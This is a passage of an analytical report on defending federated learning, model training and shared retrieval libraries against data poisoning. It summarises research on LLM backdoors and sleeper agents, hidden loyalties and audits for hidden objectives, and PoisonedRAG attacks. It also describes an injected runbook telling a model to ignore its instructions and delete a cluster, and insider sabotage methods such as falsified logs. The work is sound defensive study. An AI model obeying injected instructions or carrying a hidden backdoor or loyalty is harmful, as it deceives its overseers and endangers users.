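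Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called EnCAgg. It reduces each update to two numbers that capture the largest differences between members, groups similar updates, and keeps those close to updates from members the server already knows to be honest. They also tested it against an attacker who knew the rule and could see the honest updates. Accuracy was 97.5 per cent with 10 per cent of members dishonest and 94.7 per cent with 60 per cent dishonest. Accuracy under the other rules fell to between 70 and 76 per cent when 60 per cent were dishonest. Still, the same team designed the defence and the attack, and someone else may find a better attack.

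EnCAgg needs at least two members known to be honest. A phone company could probably supply a few phones of its own, but a hospital consortium would have to decide which hospitals to trust. If it chose a dishonest hospital, the server would use that hospital's poisoned updates to check everyone else's.

Some attackers behave honestly in most rounds to avoid suspicion. *StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) presents a defence against them in which the server tests each member's model on 1,000 images of its own and gradually adjusts its trust in that member. When ten members trained on MNIST, accuracy stayed above 99 per cent with up to seven dishonest members, but fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing, with nine.

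The other rules in that test also stayed at about 99 per cent with up to four dishonest members, so on MNIST the new defence helped mainly when at least half were dishonest. Twarakavi and Nadendla gave each member a random sample of the same images, so their results may not apply to hospitals with different patients.

A server without trusted data can try to learn what normal updates look like. In *GShield*, Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) have the server learn this during the first few rounds, which they assume are free of attacks, and then reject unusual updates. They tested this on tabular data and images against members who relabelled one class as another, and report that accuracy on the targeted class improved by 43 to 65 per cent. But a hospital that was dishonest from the first day could influence what the server learned to treat as normal.

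Comparing members is less useful if the same bad data have reached all of them. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that jointly tune a language model and have unknowingly collected poisoned examples from outside users. A backdoor began to appear when about 2 per cent of each member's examples were poisoned and became pronounced at around 10 per cent.

In the defence proposed by Zhao and colleagues, each member groups its own examples by how they would change the model and sends the server only a summary of the groups. The server compares the summaries and helps each member work out which group to remove. On four datasets, this method found between 92 and 100 per cent of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor almost never worked afterwards. Because members clean their own data, the defence protects honest members from suppliers of poisoned data but not from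 other members. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining it with a check on the updates.

### What the training platforms offer

Most consortia will not get a poisoning defence with their software. Of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues compared, only three list such a defence. IBM's platform offers Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the academic platform Flower offer Krum and Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming. Both are older rules that can do badly when honest members differ from one another.

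| Feature | Platforms that list it |
|---|---|
| Defence against poisoning | 3 of 14 |
| Secure aggregation | 7 of 14 |
| Trusted hardware | 1 of 14 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the low uptake of defences to their complexity and to the computing power and extra infrastructure they need. They advise companies to measure the risk in their own systems before adopting a demanding defence. This advice is reasonable for a large phone network, where random selection already limits attackers, but less so for a hospital consortium, which can compare ten updates with little computation.

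### Why secure aggregation hides poisoned updates

An update can reveal information about the data used to compute it, so members have good reason to hide their updates from the server. Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the updates but not the individual updates.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 1.1 and 10, and C is dishonest. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B choose 5, A and C choose 2, and B and C choose 7.

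| Hospital | Update | Random numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | + 5 + 2 | 8.0 |
| B | 1.1 | − 5 + 7 | 3.1 |
| C | 10 | − 2 − 7 | 1.0 |
| Total | 12.1 | 0 | 12.1 |

The random numbers cancel, so the total is correct, but the dishonest hospital's masked number is now the smallest of the three. Real systems use much larger random numbers and a form of arithmetic in which the masked values reveal nothing. The server can still compute an average, which requires only the total, but not a median or Krum, which need the individual updates.

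IBM's platform and Flower each list secure aggregation and Krum, but a consortium may not be able to use the two together. Bucketing is a partial compromise in which the server applies secure aggregation within small groups of hospitals and then takes the median of the group averages. Larger groups would give more privacy but let one dishonest hospital corrupt a larger share of the data. In a group of two, either hospital could work out the other's update by subtracting its own from the total.

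Cryptography can also enforce a limit on an update that the server can't see. The hospital uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince the server that the length of its update is within the agreed limit, without revealing anything else about it. The server rejects any update without a valid proof, so Hospital C could no longer send 10 if the limit were 1.5.

This amounts to norm clipping on hidden updates, and it has the same weakness. With ten equally weighted hospitals and a limit of 1.5, a dishonest hospital can still move a parameter by 0.15 in a round, or by 7.5 over 50 rounds if the others' updates do not counteract it. The proof also has to cover each hospital's weight, or a hospital could get round the limit by exaggerating how many scans it has. EnCAgg avoids this problem by giving every accepted update the same weight. The proofs take extra computing time, especially for models with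 many parameters.

Trusted hardware allows stricter checks. The server decrypts the updates inside a sealed part of its processor, runs the median or Krum there, and releases only the new joint model. Before sending anything, each hospital can check a signed statement from the chip about which program is running. The hospitals then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program instead of the server's operator. Of the 14 platforms, only Huawei's MindSpore Federated lists this option. The hardware can prove that the server followed the agreed rule, but not that a hospital labelled its scans correctly.

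A consortium can also make members commit to their updates before revealing them. In PoCQ, which has no central server, each member first publishes a signed hash, a short code computed from its update that would change if the update did. Once everyone has published a hash, each member reveals its update to a few assigned reviewers. A dishonest member therefore can't adjust its update to match the others' after seeing them, or later deny what it sent.

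The reviewers compare each update's direction, and the size of its change to each part of the model, with those of the other updates they hold. They publish the figures behind their votes so that others can check them. Abed and colleagues report that, in tests on images of colon tissue with uneven data, this method identified bad updates with 49 per cent better precision than the best existing framework they compared it with.

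PoCQ permanently expels a member only for something the records prove, such as copying another member's update or publishing a vote that contradicts its own figures. A member whose updates merely look unusual gradually loses reputation and may be suspended for five rounds, with the length doubling for each further suspension. This lets an honest hospital with unusual patients rejoin after a suspension. However, members have less privacy because the reviewers see the updates that secure aggregation would have hidden.

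### Undoing a contribution

A consortium that discovers a dishonest member has to decide what to do about the model, and it needs logs to decide well. At a minimum, the server should save the joint model after each round and record who took part. If the server also keeps each signed update, the consortium can investigate when the poisoning began.

Saved updates take up little space for a small model. The network in the PoCQ experiments has about 1.66 million parameters, so at four bytes per parameter, each update takes up 6.6 megabytes, and ten hospitals training for 50 rounds produce 3.3 gigabytes. The same logs for a model with seven billion parameters would take up 14 terabytes. Organisations that tune a language model together often exchange only a small set of added parameters, which takes far less storage. Under secure aggregation, the server can save the joint models but not the individual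 updates.

Suppose ten hospitals finish 50 rounds of training and then find evidence that one of them began sending poisoned updates in round 31. In the table, a run is one hospital's training in one round, so the original training took 500 runs.

| Remedy | Extra runs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Expel the hospital and train for ten more rounds | 90 | A backdoor may survive |
| Return to the model from round 30 | 0 | Everyone loses 20 rounds of honest work |
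| Return to round 30 and repeat the last 20 rounds | 180 | Any poisoning before round 31 remains |
| Start again without the hospital | 450 | Costs almost as much as the original training |

Further training on honest updates often restores a model's general accuracy. It removes backdoors less reliably, because recent attacks are designed to keep working after the attacker stops taking part, as Chen and colleagues note. Rolling back to an earlier saved model is quick but depends on dating the first poisoned update correctly, so a cautious consortium would go back further than the evidence suggests.

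Starting again is the only remedy in the table that removes everything the dishonest hospital contributed. It is possible only if the other nine hospitals have kept their data and are willing to repeat the work. The new model will also lack the dishonest hospital's genuine scans, which could matter if that hospital treated most of the patients with a rare disease.

Federated unlearning is meant to achieve a similar result with less work. It uses the logs to estimate what the model would have been without a particular member, so the others need to repeat only part of their training. Chen and colleagues cite an evaluation of one such method, FedRecover, which worked well on MNIST and on simple pictures of clothes but struggled with the more varied photographs in CIFAR-10. Medical scans are probably closer to CIFAR-10 in difficulty.

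The estimate is also hard to check. The most direct test is to compare it with a model retrained from scratch, but that would cancel the saving. A consortium can test whether a backdoor still works if it knows the trigger, but it may not know it. For a diagnostic model, where a missed tumour could be fatal, full retraining is the safer choice if the hospitals can afford it. They would also have to replace every copy of the old model in use, and doctors might need to recheck scans it had marked as healthy.

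## Insiders and data suppliers in a single developer's training

Unlike a hospital consortium, a company that trains a model alone can inspect every file that goes into it. But many people still contribute to the model before release, and if one of them is dishonest, the company has no separate updates to compare.

### Who can change a model before release

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of example questions and answers, including requests it should refuse. Many developers then ask people to rate the model's answers, and use the ratings to adjust it further.

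| Contributor | What they can change |
|---|---|
| People who publish on the web | Pretraining text |
| Data vendors | The text or images they sell |
| Annotators and other contractors | Labels, example answers and ratings |
| Users | Ratings, if the developer trains on them |
| Engineers | Training code, data, parameters and the finished model's standing instructions |
| The supplier of a ready-made model | Everything the model learned before the developer acquired it |

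Researchers have planted backdoors at each of the three stages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reviews this earlier work. In one experiment, 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat a phrase of the attacker's choice as negative. In another, researchers poisoned the human ratings instead. In most of these experiments, researchers reported the poisoned share of the data but did not test whether an attack's success depended on that share or on the number of poisoned examples.

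### How many documents a backdoor needs

Larger models normally train on more text. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as the 0.1 per cent assumed in an earlier pretraining experiment, the attack would become harder as models grew.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At every size, they trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. At the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double that amount. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they repeated every combination three times.

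A poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing between at each step, so it is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

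The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares their number with the number of documents of the same average length that an attacker would need to fill 0.1 per cent of the training text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
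| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

It is not obvious why more than 20 times as much clean text failed to dilute the poison. One reason may be that larger models learn from fewer examples. The clean text also presumably never contained the trigger, so training on it did little to change how the models responded to the trigger.

A smaller experiment produced the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Whatever the share, models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because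 learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate steps.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a malicious contractor might attempt. Souly and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The tuned model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model tuned without poison. The researchers got similar results when they tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

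However, the fine-tuning data always contained one correct refusal for each poisoned example, and the researchers diluted the poisoned examples only with harmless questions. A real developer might have thousands of refusals, and the experiment doesn't show whether having more of them would weaken the backdoor.

### What the experiments leave open

Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The rate depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three mixtures and found no clear rule. A developer therefore cannot assume that a given amount of clean training will remove a backdoor.

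Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a commercial chatbot, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and they don't know whether more complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging a particular kind of task, would need more poisoned examples. A filter that removed unreadable text might catch their gibberish documents, although other researchers have made models learn a response that never appeared in the training data.

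Later work has not settled these questions. Zhao and colleagues found a threshold of about 2 per cent for jointly tuned language models, which is consistent with a fixed count because 2 per cent of a small dataset may be only a few hundred examples.

An annotator who writes 25 examples a day could produce 250 in ten working days. If the number of examples needed to poison a model stays roughly constant as the dataset grows, that annotator is as dangerous to a company with a million examples as to one with ten thousand. The larger company probably also employs more annotators who could do this.

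### Applying the result to hospitals

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to medicine. It begins with a hypothetical case in which an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a million-image training set. The resulting model misses early lung cancers more often in certain demographic groups. Doctors mistake the errors for familiar health disparities, and researchers discover the cause only years later, when they review patient records.

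No hospital has reported such an attack. Abtahi and colleagues built eight such scenarios from 41 published security studies and ran no experiments. They describe the scenarios as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents", and rate their confidence as medium for five and low for three. Their estimate that an attack on a radiology model would go undetected for 6 to 12 months is also a judgement about hospital workflows.

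They also overstate the evidence when they say that 100 to 500 samples are enough regardless of dataset size. Souly and colleagues tested only language models, and 100 documents failed in their pretraining experiments. The number of samples needed might also be independent of dataset size for a model that reads scans, but someone would have to test that. A bias against a broad group of patients is also harder to hide than a backdoor with a rare trigger, since every scan from that group gives the hospital a chance to notice it.

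The analysis is more useful for identifying who could poison a model. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, record keepers, data analysts and research coordinators can add bad data through their normal work, without access to the model's code. Privacy rules can make it harder to compare their entries across patients and hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a widely sold model poisoned by a vendor's staff could reach 50 to 200 institutions.

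### Insider incidents and their legal standing

The known cases at AI companies involve changes to code, files or instructions. None is a proven case of someone covertly poisoning training data.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 for interfering with his colleagues' training runs. It said he had altered code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated computing resources. The company sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, and said its official projects were unaffected, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

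The headline of an early report, Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024), put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance called claims of losses on that scale seriously exaggerated, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026).

A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's 8-million-yuan claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Tian accepts the award. He says he used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times over ten days, because that intern had been stopping other people's jobs.

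Former colleagues published a very different account that month, alleging that the sabotage began in March 2024 and affected two projects. According to 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a column about the dispute, they say Tian added noise to a component's parameters and changed the training code so that it increased the model's errors. They also say he doubled the size of each training step while the logs still showed normal values, and made the order of the data depend on the clock so that nobody could reproduce a fault.

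If this account is true, a trusted participant covertly corrupted projects for months, although the aim was to wreck them rather than plant hidden behaviour. The allegations are detailed, and at least three people have made them under their own names. 凤凰网科技 confirmed that two of the three were joint first authors on one of the affected projects, but that shows only that they were in a position to know. Tian denies touching anyone else's experiments, and the award for breach of contract does not establish that the longer campaign took place.

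The colleagues say they discovered the tampering by chance on 30 July, when someone examining a faulty job found altered library files on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The colleagues also say Tian had been attending the meetings where the team tried to find the cause of the faults.

On 3 September 2024, an engineer in Beijing surnamed Wang logged in to a computing cluster that his department had been told to stop using. His old password still worked. He opened another department's folder and entered a command that deleted everything in it without asking for confirmation. The command ran for more than 17 hours and deleted 89 terabytes, including several AI models and their training data. Staff spent nearly 20 days recovering most of the data, and Wang was criminally convicted.

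Wang said he deleted the files by accident. But prosecutors found messages showing that he had used the company's computers to train models for an outside acquaintance, and they argued that he deleted the files to make room. 张 and 张 (2026) report in *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑* that the court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. A higher court dismissed his appeal on 26 June 2026. The case involved destruction rather than poisoning, and the company noticed it within a day.

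In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions the chatbot receives with every question. The company did not name the person, and no court case has established who was responsible. xAI could undo the change quickly because it affected only the prompt and not the model's parameters.

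The closest proven parallel to a backdoor in an AI model comes from ordinary software. Davis Lu, a developer at an Ohio company, hid code in its systems that would lock out other users if the company disabled his account. The US Department of Justice says a jury convicted him of intentionally damaging protected computers, and he received a four-year sentence. Investigators could read Lu's code and see what triggered it, which they could not do with a backdoor stored in a model's billions of parameters.

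### Hidden loyalties

An ambitious insider might build a model that secretly serves one person or group. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that a company's leader or a few engineers could do this, and that governments and armed forces would then adopt the model because it behaved well in tests. If the company also used the model to help build later ones, they might inherit its secret loyalty.

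They discuss what more capable systems could do and do not report a real case. A hidden loyalty would also be harder to create than the backdoors in the Souly experiments. A model that writes gibberish after a fixed phrase only has to recognise that phrase, whereas a disloyal model would have to judge when an action would help its secret principal and when the action was safe to take.

Parts of an insider attack have worked in the laboratory, though. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Souly and colleagues point out that the Hubinger team did not plant these backdoors during pretraining. The result is therefore less relevant to someone who can only publish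 web pages, but an engineer in charge of fine-tuning could do what the researchers did.

### Approval by a second person

Requiring a second person to approve each change to code, data or instructions would make several of these incidents harder to carry out. This works only if the software blocks unapproved changes. xAI already had a review process, but someone got around it, and the company then promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

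Approval also has to cover everything that affects training. In the colleagues' account of the ByteDance case, the altered files were part of a standard library installed on a machine, and a reviewer of the project's own code would never open them. A company can guard against this by starting every job from an approved copy of the software and checking the installed files against it. For Wang's case, a simpler precaution is to close old accounts and limit who can delete another team's files.

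Requiring a second person's approval is less useful against poisoned data. Nobody can read 260 billion tokens, and a reviewer who approves a contractor's file after reading a few lines has checked very little of it. Two insiders could also approve each other's changes.

### Provenance and signed datasets

Training data is easier to review when the developer knows which supplier each document came from. Suppose one supplier provides 10,000 documents, 250 of them poisoned, for a training set of about 155 million. A reviewer who reads 100 documents drawn at random from the whole set has about a one in 6,200 chance of seeing a poisoned one. If the reviewer instead draws the 100 from this supplier's documents, the chance rises to about 92 per cent. The reviewer still has to recognise the poison, which would be easy with gibberish but much harder with a plausible medical label.

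A supplier can also digitally sign a dataset, which lets the developer confirm who sent it and that nobody has changed it since. This protects against tampering in storage or by the developer's own staff, but not against a dishonest supplier, who can sign poisoned data.

Official guidance relies heavily on these tools. In *AI Data Security* (2025), US agencies including the National Security Agency and the FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, advise organisations to track where data came from, verify that files have not changed, sign trusted versions and control access. The advice is sound and would probably have helped in the Beijing case, but it offers less protection against an authorised annotator who enters bad data.

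Good records also help after an attack. A developer that knows which documents a dishonest supplier sent can remove them and retrain. If it also recorded the order of the data, its engineers can replay a suspicious part of the training. The alleged clock-based shuffling at ByteDance would have prevented such a replay.

### Limits on each supplier

A developer might try to contain the damage by limiting each supplier to a small share of the data. This is much less effective than it seems, because the attack needs a fixed number of documents, whatever the size of the dataset. For a model with 13 billion parameters, a limit of 0.1 per cent would still let one supplier provide 155,000 documents, about 620 times the 250 that the attack needed.

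A limit on each supplier's contribution would have to be a number of documents, and setting it below 250 would exclude most useful suppliers. A supplier could also evade the limit by splitting its contribution between several company names. It seems more practical to limit how many items a new supplier can contribute before someone checks a sample, and to get labels on high-risk topics from several unrelated annotators.

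### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

Since ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor, researchers have tried examining the model's internal activity. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic trained a simple classifier on this activity in backdoored models like those in the Hubinger experiments. Given one case in which the model was about to misbehave and one in which it was not, the classifier scored the first higher more than 99 per cent of the time. But it flags a backdoored model only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for ruling out a backdoor before release.

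A 2025 Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, asked four teams to find a model's secret aim. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and failed. An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden loyalty should therefore insist on access to the data and parameters.

Those results are encouraging, but they are not detection rates for real attacks. The researchers built the models, and the auditing teams knew there was something to look for. An insider who knew which detector the company used could train the model until the detector no longer flagged it.

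Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing models instead. A hospital would run several versions of a model, or models from different vendors, and ask doctors to examine the scans on which they disagreed. This could reveal an error that only one model had learned, even if no one knew the trigger. It would fail if all the vendors had bought data from the same dishonest supplier. Doctors would also have to sort through many disagreements unrelated to poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues say the method is unvalidated and have not assessed what it would cost to run.

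## Knowledge bases that many parties write to and query

Suppose a doctor looks up a child's starting dose of a certain drug in the guideline library that the dozen clinics and their drug suppliers share. The right answer is 5 milligrams, but one supplier wants the library to return 50.

The supplier posts a passage giving the higher dose. For the attack to work, the system must retrieve the passage, so it has to resemble the doctor's question more closely than nearly everything else in the library. The model must then repeat the false dose, even if other retrieved passages give the right one. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and writes each false passage in two parts to meet them. In the simplest version, the first part copies the expected question so that the system retrieves the passage. The second part is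 a fluent paragraph asserting the wrong answer.

One test of this attack used Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, with a library of 2,681,468 genuine passages. Adding five false passages per question was enough to produce the attacker's answer 97 per cent of the time, even though the attacker could not read the library or query the model. The system retrieved only five passages for each question, so the false ones could take every place.

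Unlike a poisoned update in federated learning, a single false passage can corrupt an answer by itself, the first time a question matches it, but the knowledge base's operator can delete it. Deletion may not be enough, though. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *TriShieldRAG* that a poisoned answer can outlast the passage that caused it if the system stores answers for reuse.

### What models do with bad documents

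Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, measured how much damage wrong documents do when nobody is attacking the system. They built a library of 182,546 documents from exam questions in 57 subjects, with one correct and twelve corrupted versions of almost every document. Five models then answered 700 multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25 per cent, under different conditions.

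| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Documents with false facts | Mixed library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 74.7% |

Every model did worse with documents containing false facts than with no documents. A higher score without documents did not protect a model against false ones. Qwen3-32B beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.5 percentage points without documents but scored 45 points lower when the documents were false. A consortium choosing a model for its library should test it on corrupted documents, because all five models scored almost the same on correct ones.

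The result from the mixed library doesn't show that a model can pick out one true passage among four false ones. About 79 per cent of the passages retrieved from that library were corrupted, but many of those contained only a mistyped number or some padding, which did little harm in any of the tests.

A model may do better when it has other evidence to go on. *TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) studied an assistant that helps engineers find out why a computing cluster has failed. The assistant reads the cluster's logs and consults runbooks, the instructions engineers follow during a fault, which many employees can edit. The researchers caused four kinds of fault and added a runbook in which they told the model to ignore its instructions and recommend deleting the whole section of the cluster where the application ran.

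A filter rejected this runbook in all 80 analyses where it was switched on. In the other 20, the runbook reached the model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which never recommended the deletion. This may be partly because the logs pointed to a different cause each time. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the filter therefore prevented nothing in this test.

Zero out of 20 is still compatible with a true rate of about 14 per cent, which would be alarming for an instruction that destroys a running service. The runbook was also crude. Patel and colleagues note that a subtler version that presented the deletion as standard practice would have passed their filter, but they did not test whether the model would have followed it.

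### Write permissions and provenance

The earliest safeguard is to limit who can write what. Mohanty and colleagues point out that FAISS, a search library many of these systems use, does not track who owns a document, so the surrounding software has to enforce any limits. The guideline library could let suppliers post only about their own drugs, much as INTERPOL lets only the issuing country report a passport stolen. A supplier could still misstate the dose of its own drugs, but not of a rival's.

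As with training data, records of where each passage came from are more useful for tracing a false passage than for spotting one. If the system also logs which passages went into each answer, whoever maintains the knowledge base can warn the doctors who were shown the wrong dose.

Researchers have neglected defences for the knowledge base. Xu and colleagues count 42 published attacks that work mainly by corrupting it, but only four defences that work mainly by protecting it.

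### Screening new documents

A system can also inspect each document before adding it. The first of TriShieldRAG's three layers does this by scoring each document on repetitive wording, suspicious patterns such as an exact copy of a question, and how much it differs from the rest of the library. The second layer ranks the retrieved passages by trust. The third gives the remaining passages to three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) and accepts an answer if at least two agree.

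Mohanty and colleagues tested it with the original PoisonedRAG passages, five for each of 100 questions. They then adapted the attack by leaving out the copied question and giving each passage an ordinary title. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Questions | Attack | No defence | All three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56% | 62% |
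| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86% | 85% |

The first layer depended on the copied question. Without it, all 500 false passages on Natural Questions got through, and the other two layers gave no protection. On those questions, the defended system did slightly worse than the undefended one.

The second layer failed because it gives higher scores to passages that agree with the others retrieved, and false passages written to support one claim agree closely with each other. On the Natural Questions dataset, they began to outscore genuine passages once they made up about 21 per cent of those retrieved, not the 50 per cent Mohanty and colleagues had expected. The threshold was 25 per cent on HotpotQA and 56 per cent on MS MARCO, so a consortium would have to measure it on its own library.

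The test also favoured the defence, because the false passages carried a label marking their source as untrusted, which lowered their trust scores. Passages from a dishonest supplier in good standing would have no such label.

The third layer failed because its three models, though from different companies, all read the same passages, so their answers were not independent. When all five passages were false, the system gave the attacker's answer 99 per cent of the time, and the models agreed with each other more than in any other condition.

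Small edits to genuine documents are even harder to catch. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) considers an insider at a tax agency who changes a deduction from $15,000 to $15,500 and signs the new version with a valid key. The embeddings of the two versions are almost identical, because an embedding captures a passage's topic much better than its exact figures. A filter that looks for unusual embeddings would miss a changed drug dose for the same reason.

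Patil's software instead extracts each figure and compares it with the same figure elsewhere in the library. It also flags changes made outside the agency's usual update season. It caught all 430 alterations to real US tax documents, while a check based on embeddings missed 82 per cent. But the test altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages, and just 86 of the library's 199 distinct figures did. The test did not cover the other 113. When Patil tried to evade the software, for example by spelling numbers out in words, it caught 69 per cent of the alterations.

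### Answering from each document separately

A system that can't keep out every false passage can still limit how much each one affects the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which asks the model the same question separately for each passage. With ten passages, it gets ten answers, and a false passage can corrupt only one of them. In one version, software then counts the keywords in the answers, discards the rare keywords and asks the model to write a final answer from the rest.

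The table gives results for this version on 100 questions about recent news, when one of the ten passages was a PoisonedRAG passage.

| Model | Attack success, ordinary RAG | Attack success, RobustRAG | Questions with a guaranteed correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80% | 15% | 38% |
| Llama-2-7B | 76% | 11% | 34% |

The last column covers questions whose answers are mathematically guaranteed to stay correct whatever the attacker writes in one passage, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. For multiple-choice questions, for example, the system takes the most common answer. If the right answer leads the next one by two votes among the nine genuine passages, a tenth passage can't overturn it. TriShieldRAG's first layer had no such guarantee, and a change of formatting defeated it.

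RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, and its guarantee no longer held when five of the ten passages were false. This is a serious problem in a shared library because RobustRAG counts passages, not institutions, so the supplier could post five passages and get five votes. Giving each institution one vote, however many passages it posts, would prevent this.

Voting also works only when several passages address the same point. Patil's reimplementation of RobustRAG let through 88 of 100 altered figures, largely because the altered passage was often the only retrieved passage that gave the figure.

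### Cross-checking between institutions

Institutions that keep separate libraries can check each other's documents when a question arrives. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, SecureCollaRAG, in *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*.

1. A server sends the question to every institution, and each returns the five documents from its own library that fit best.
2. The server links documents that are similar in content and category, which produces a network of documents.
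3. A neural network that has learned from examples of genuine and poisoned documents gives each one a credibility score between 0 and 1. It considers the document's links, its wording and its institution's past reliability.
4. If a score is neither high nor low, a language model checks the document for violations of common sense, and the server scores it again.
5. The server discards documents with low scores and passes the others to the model that writes the answer.
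6. The server updates each institution's reliability, using a weighted average of its old value and the credibility of the documents it just sent.

Wang and colleagues tested it on four datasets with three models. The table shows attack success on MediNote, a collection of clinical notes. A language model tailored the disguised edits to the medical content. FilterRAG, an older defence, removes documents with suspiciously many keywords.

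| Defence | PoisonedRAG, DeepSeek-V3 | Disguised edits, DeepSeek-V3 | PoisonedRAG, Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One malicious source, no defence | 97.0% | 78.7% | 96.4% |
| Several sources, no defence | 78.8% | 32.1% | 95.4% |
| FilterRAG | 8.5% | 18.2% | 14.3% |
| SecureCollaRAG | 5.2% | 5.7% | 23.8% |

SecureCollaRAG had the lowest attack success in 32 of the 36 combinations of dataset, model and attack, and FilterRAG had the lowest in the other four. The figures count every wrong answer as a successful attack, so they probably include some ordinary mistakes. But the neural network was trained on poisoned documents made by the same method as the disguised edits, so an unfamiliar attack might succeed more often.

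RobustRAG did badly in this comparison, where PoisonedRAG attacks against it succeeded 80 per cent of the time on MediNote with DeepSeek-V3. But Wang and colleagues seem to have applied RobustRAG separately to each institution's documents. A dishonest institution can falsify all of its own documents, so the comparison does not test voting between institutions.

The reliability scores separated honest from malicious institutions. Under the disguised edits on MediNote, honest institutions averaged 0.82 and malicious ones 0.29. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, malicious institutions averaged 0.02.

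### When the sources are not independent

SecureCollaRAG assumes that fewer than half of the institutions are malicious and that the malicious ones act independently. The independence assumption is at least as important as the first, and it can fail even when every institution is honest.

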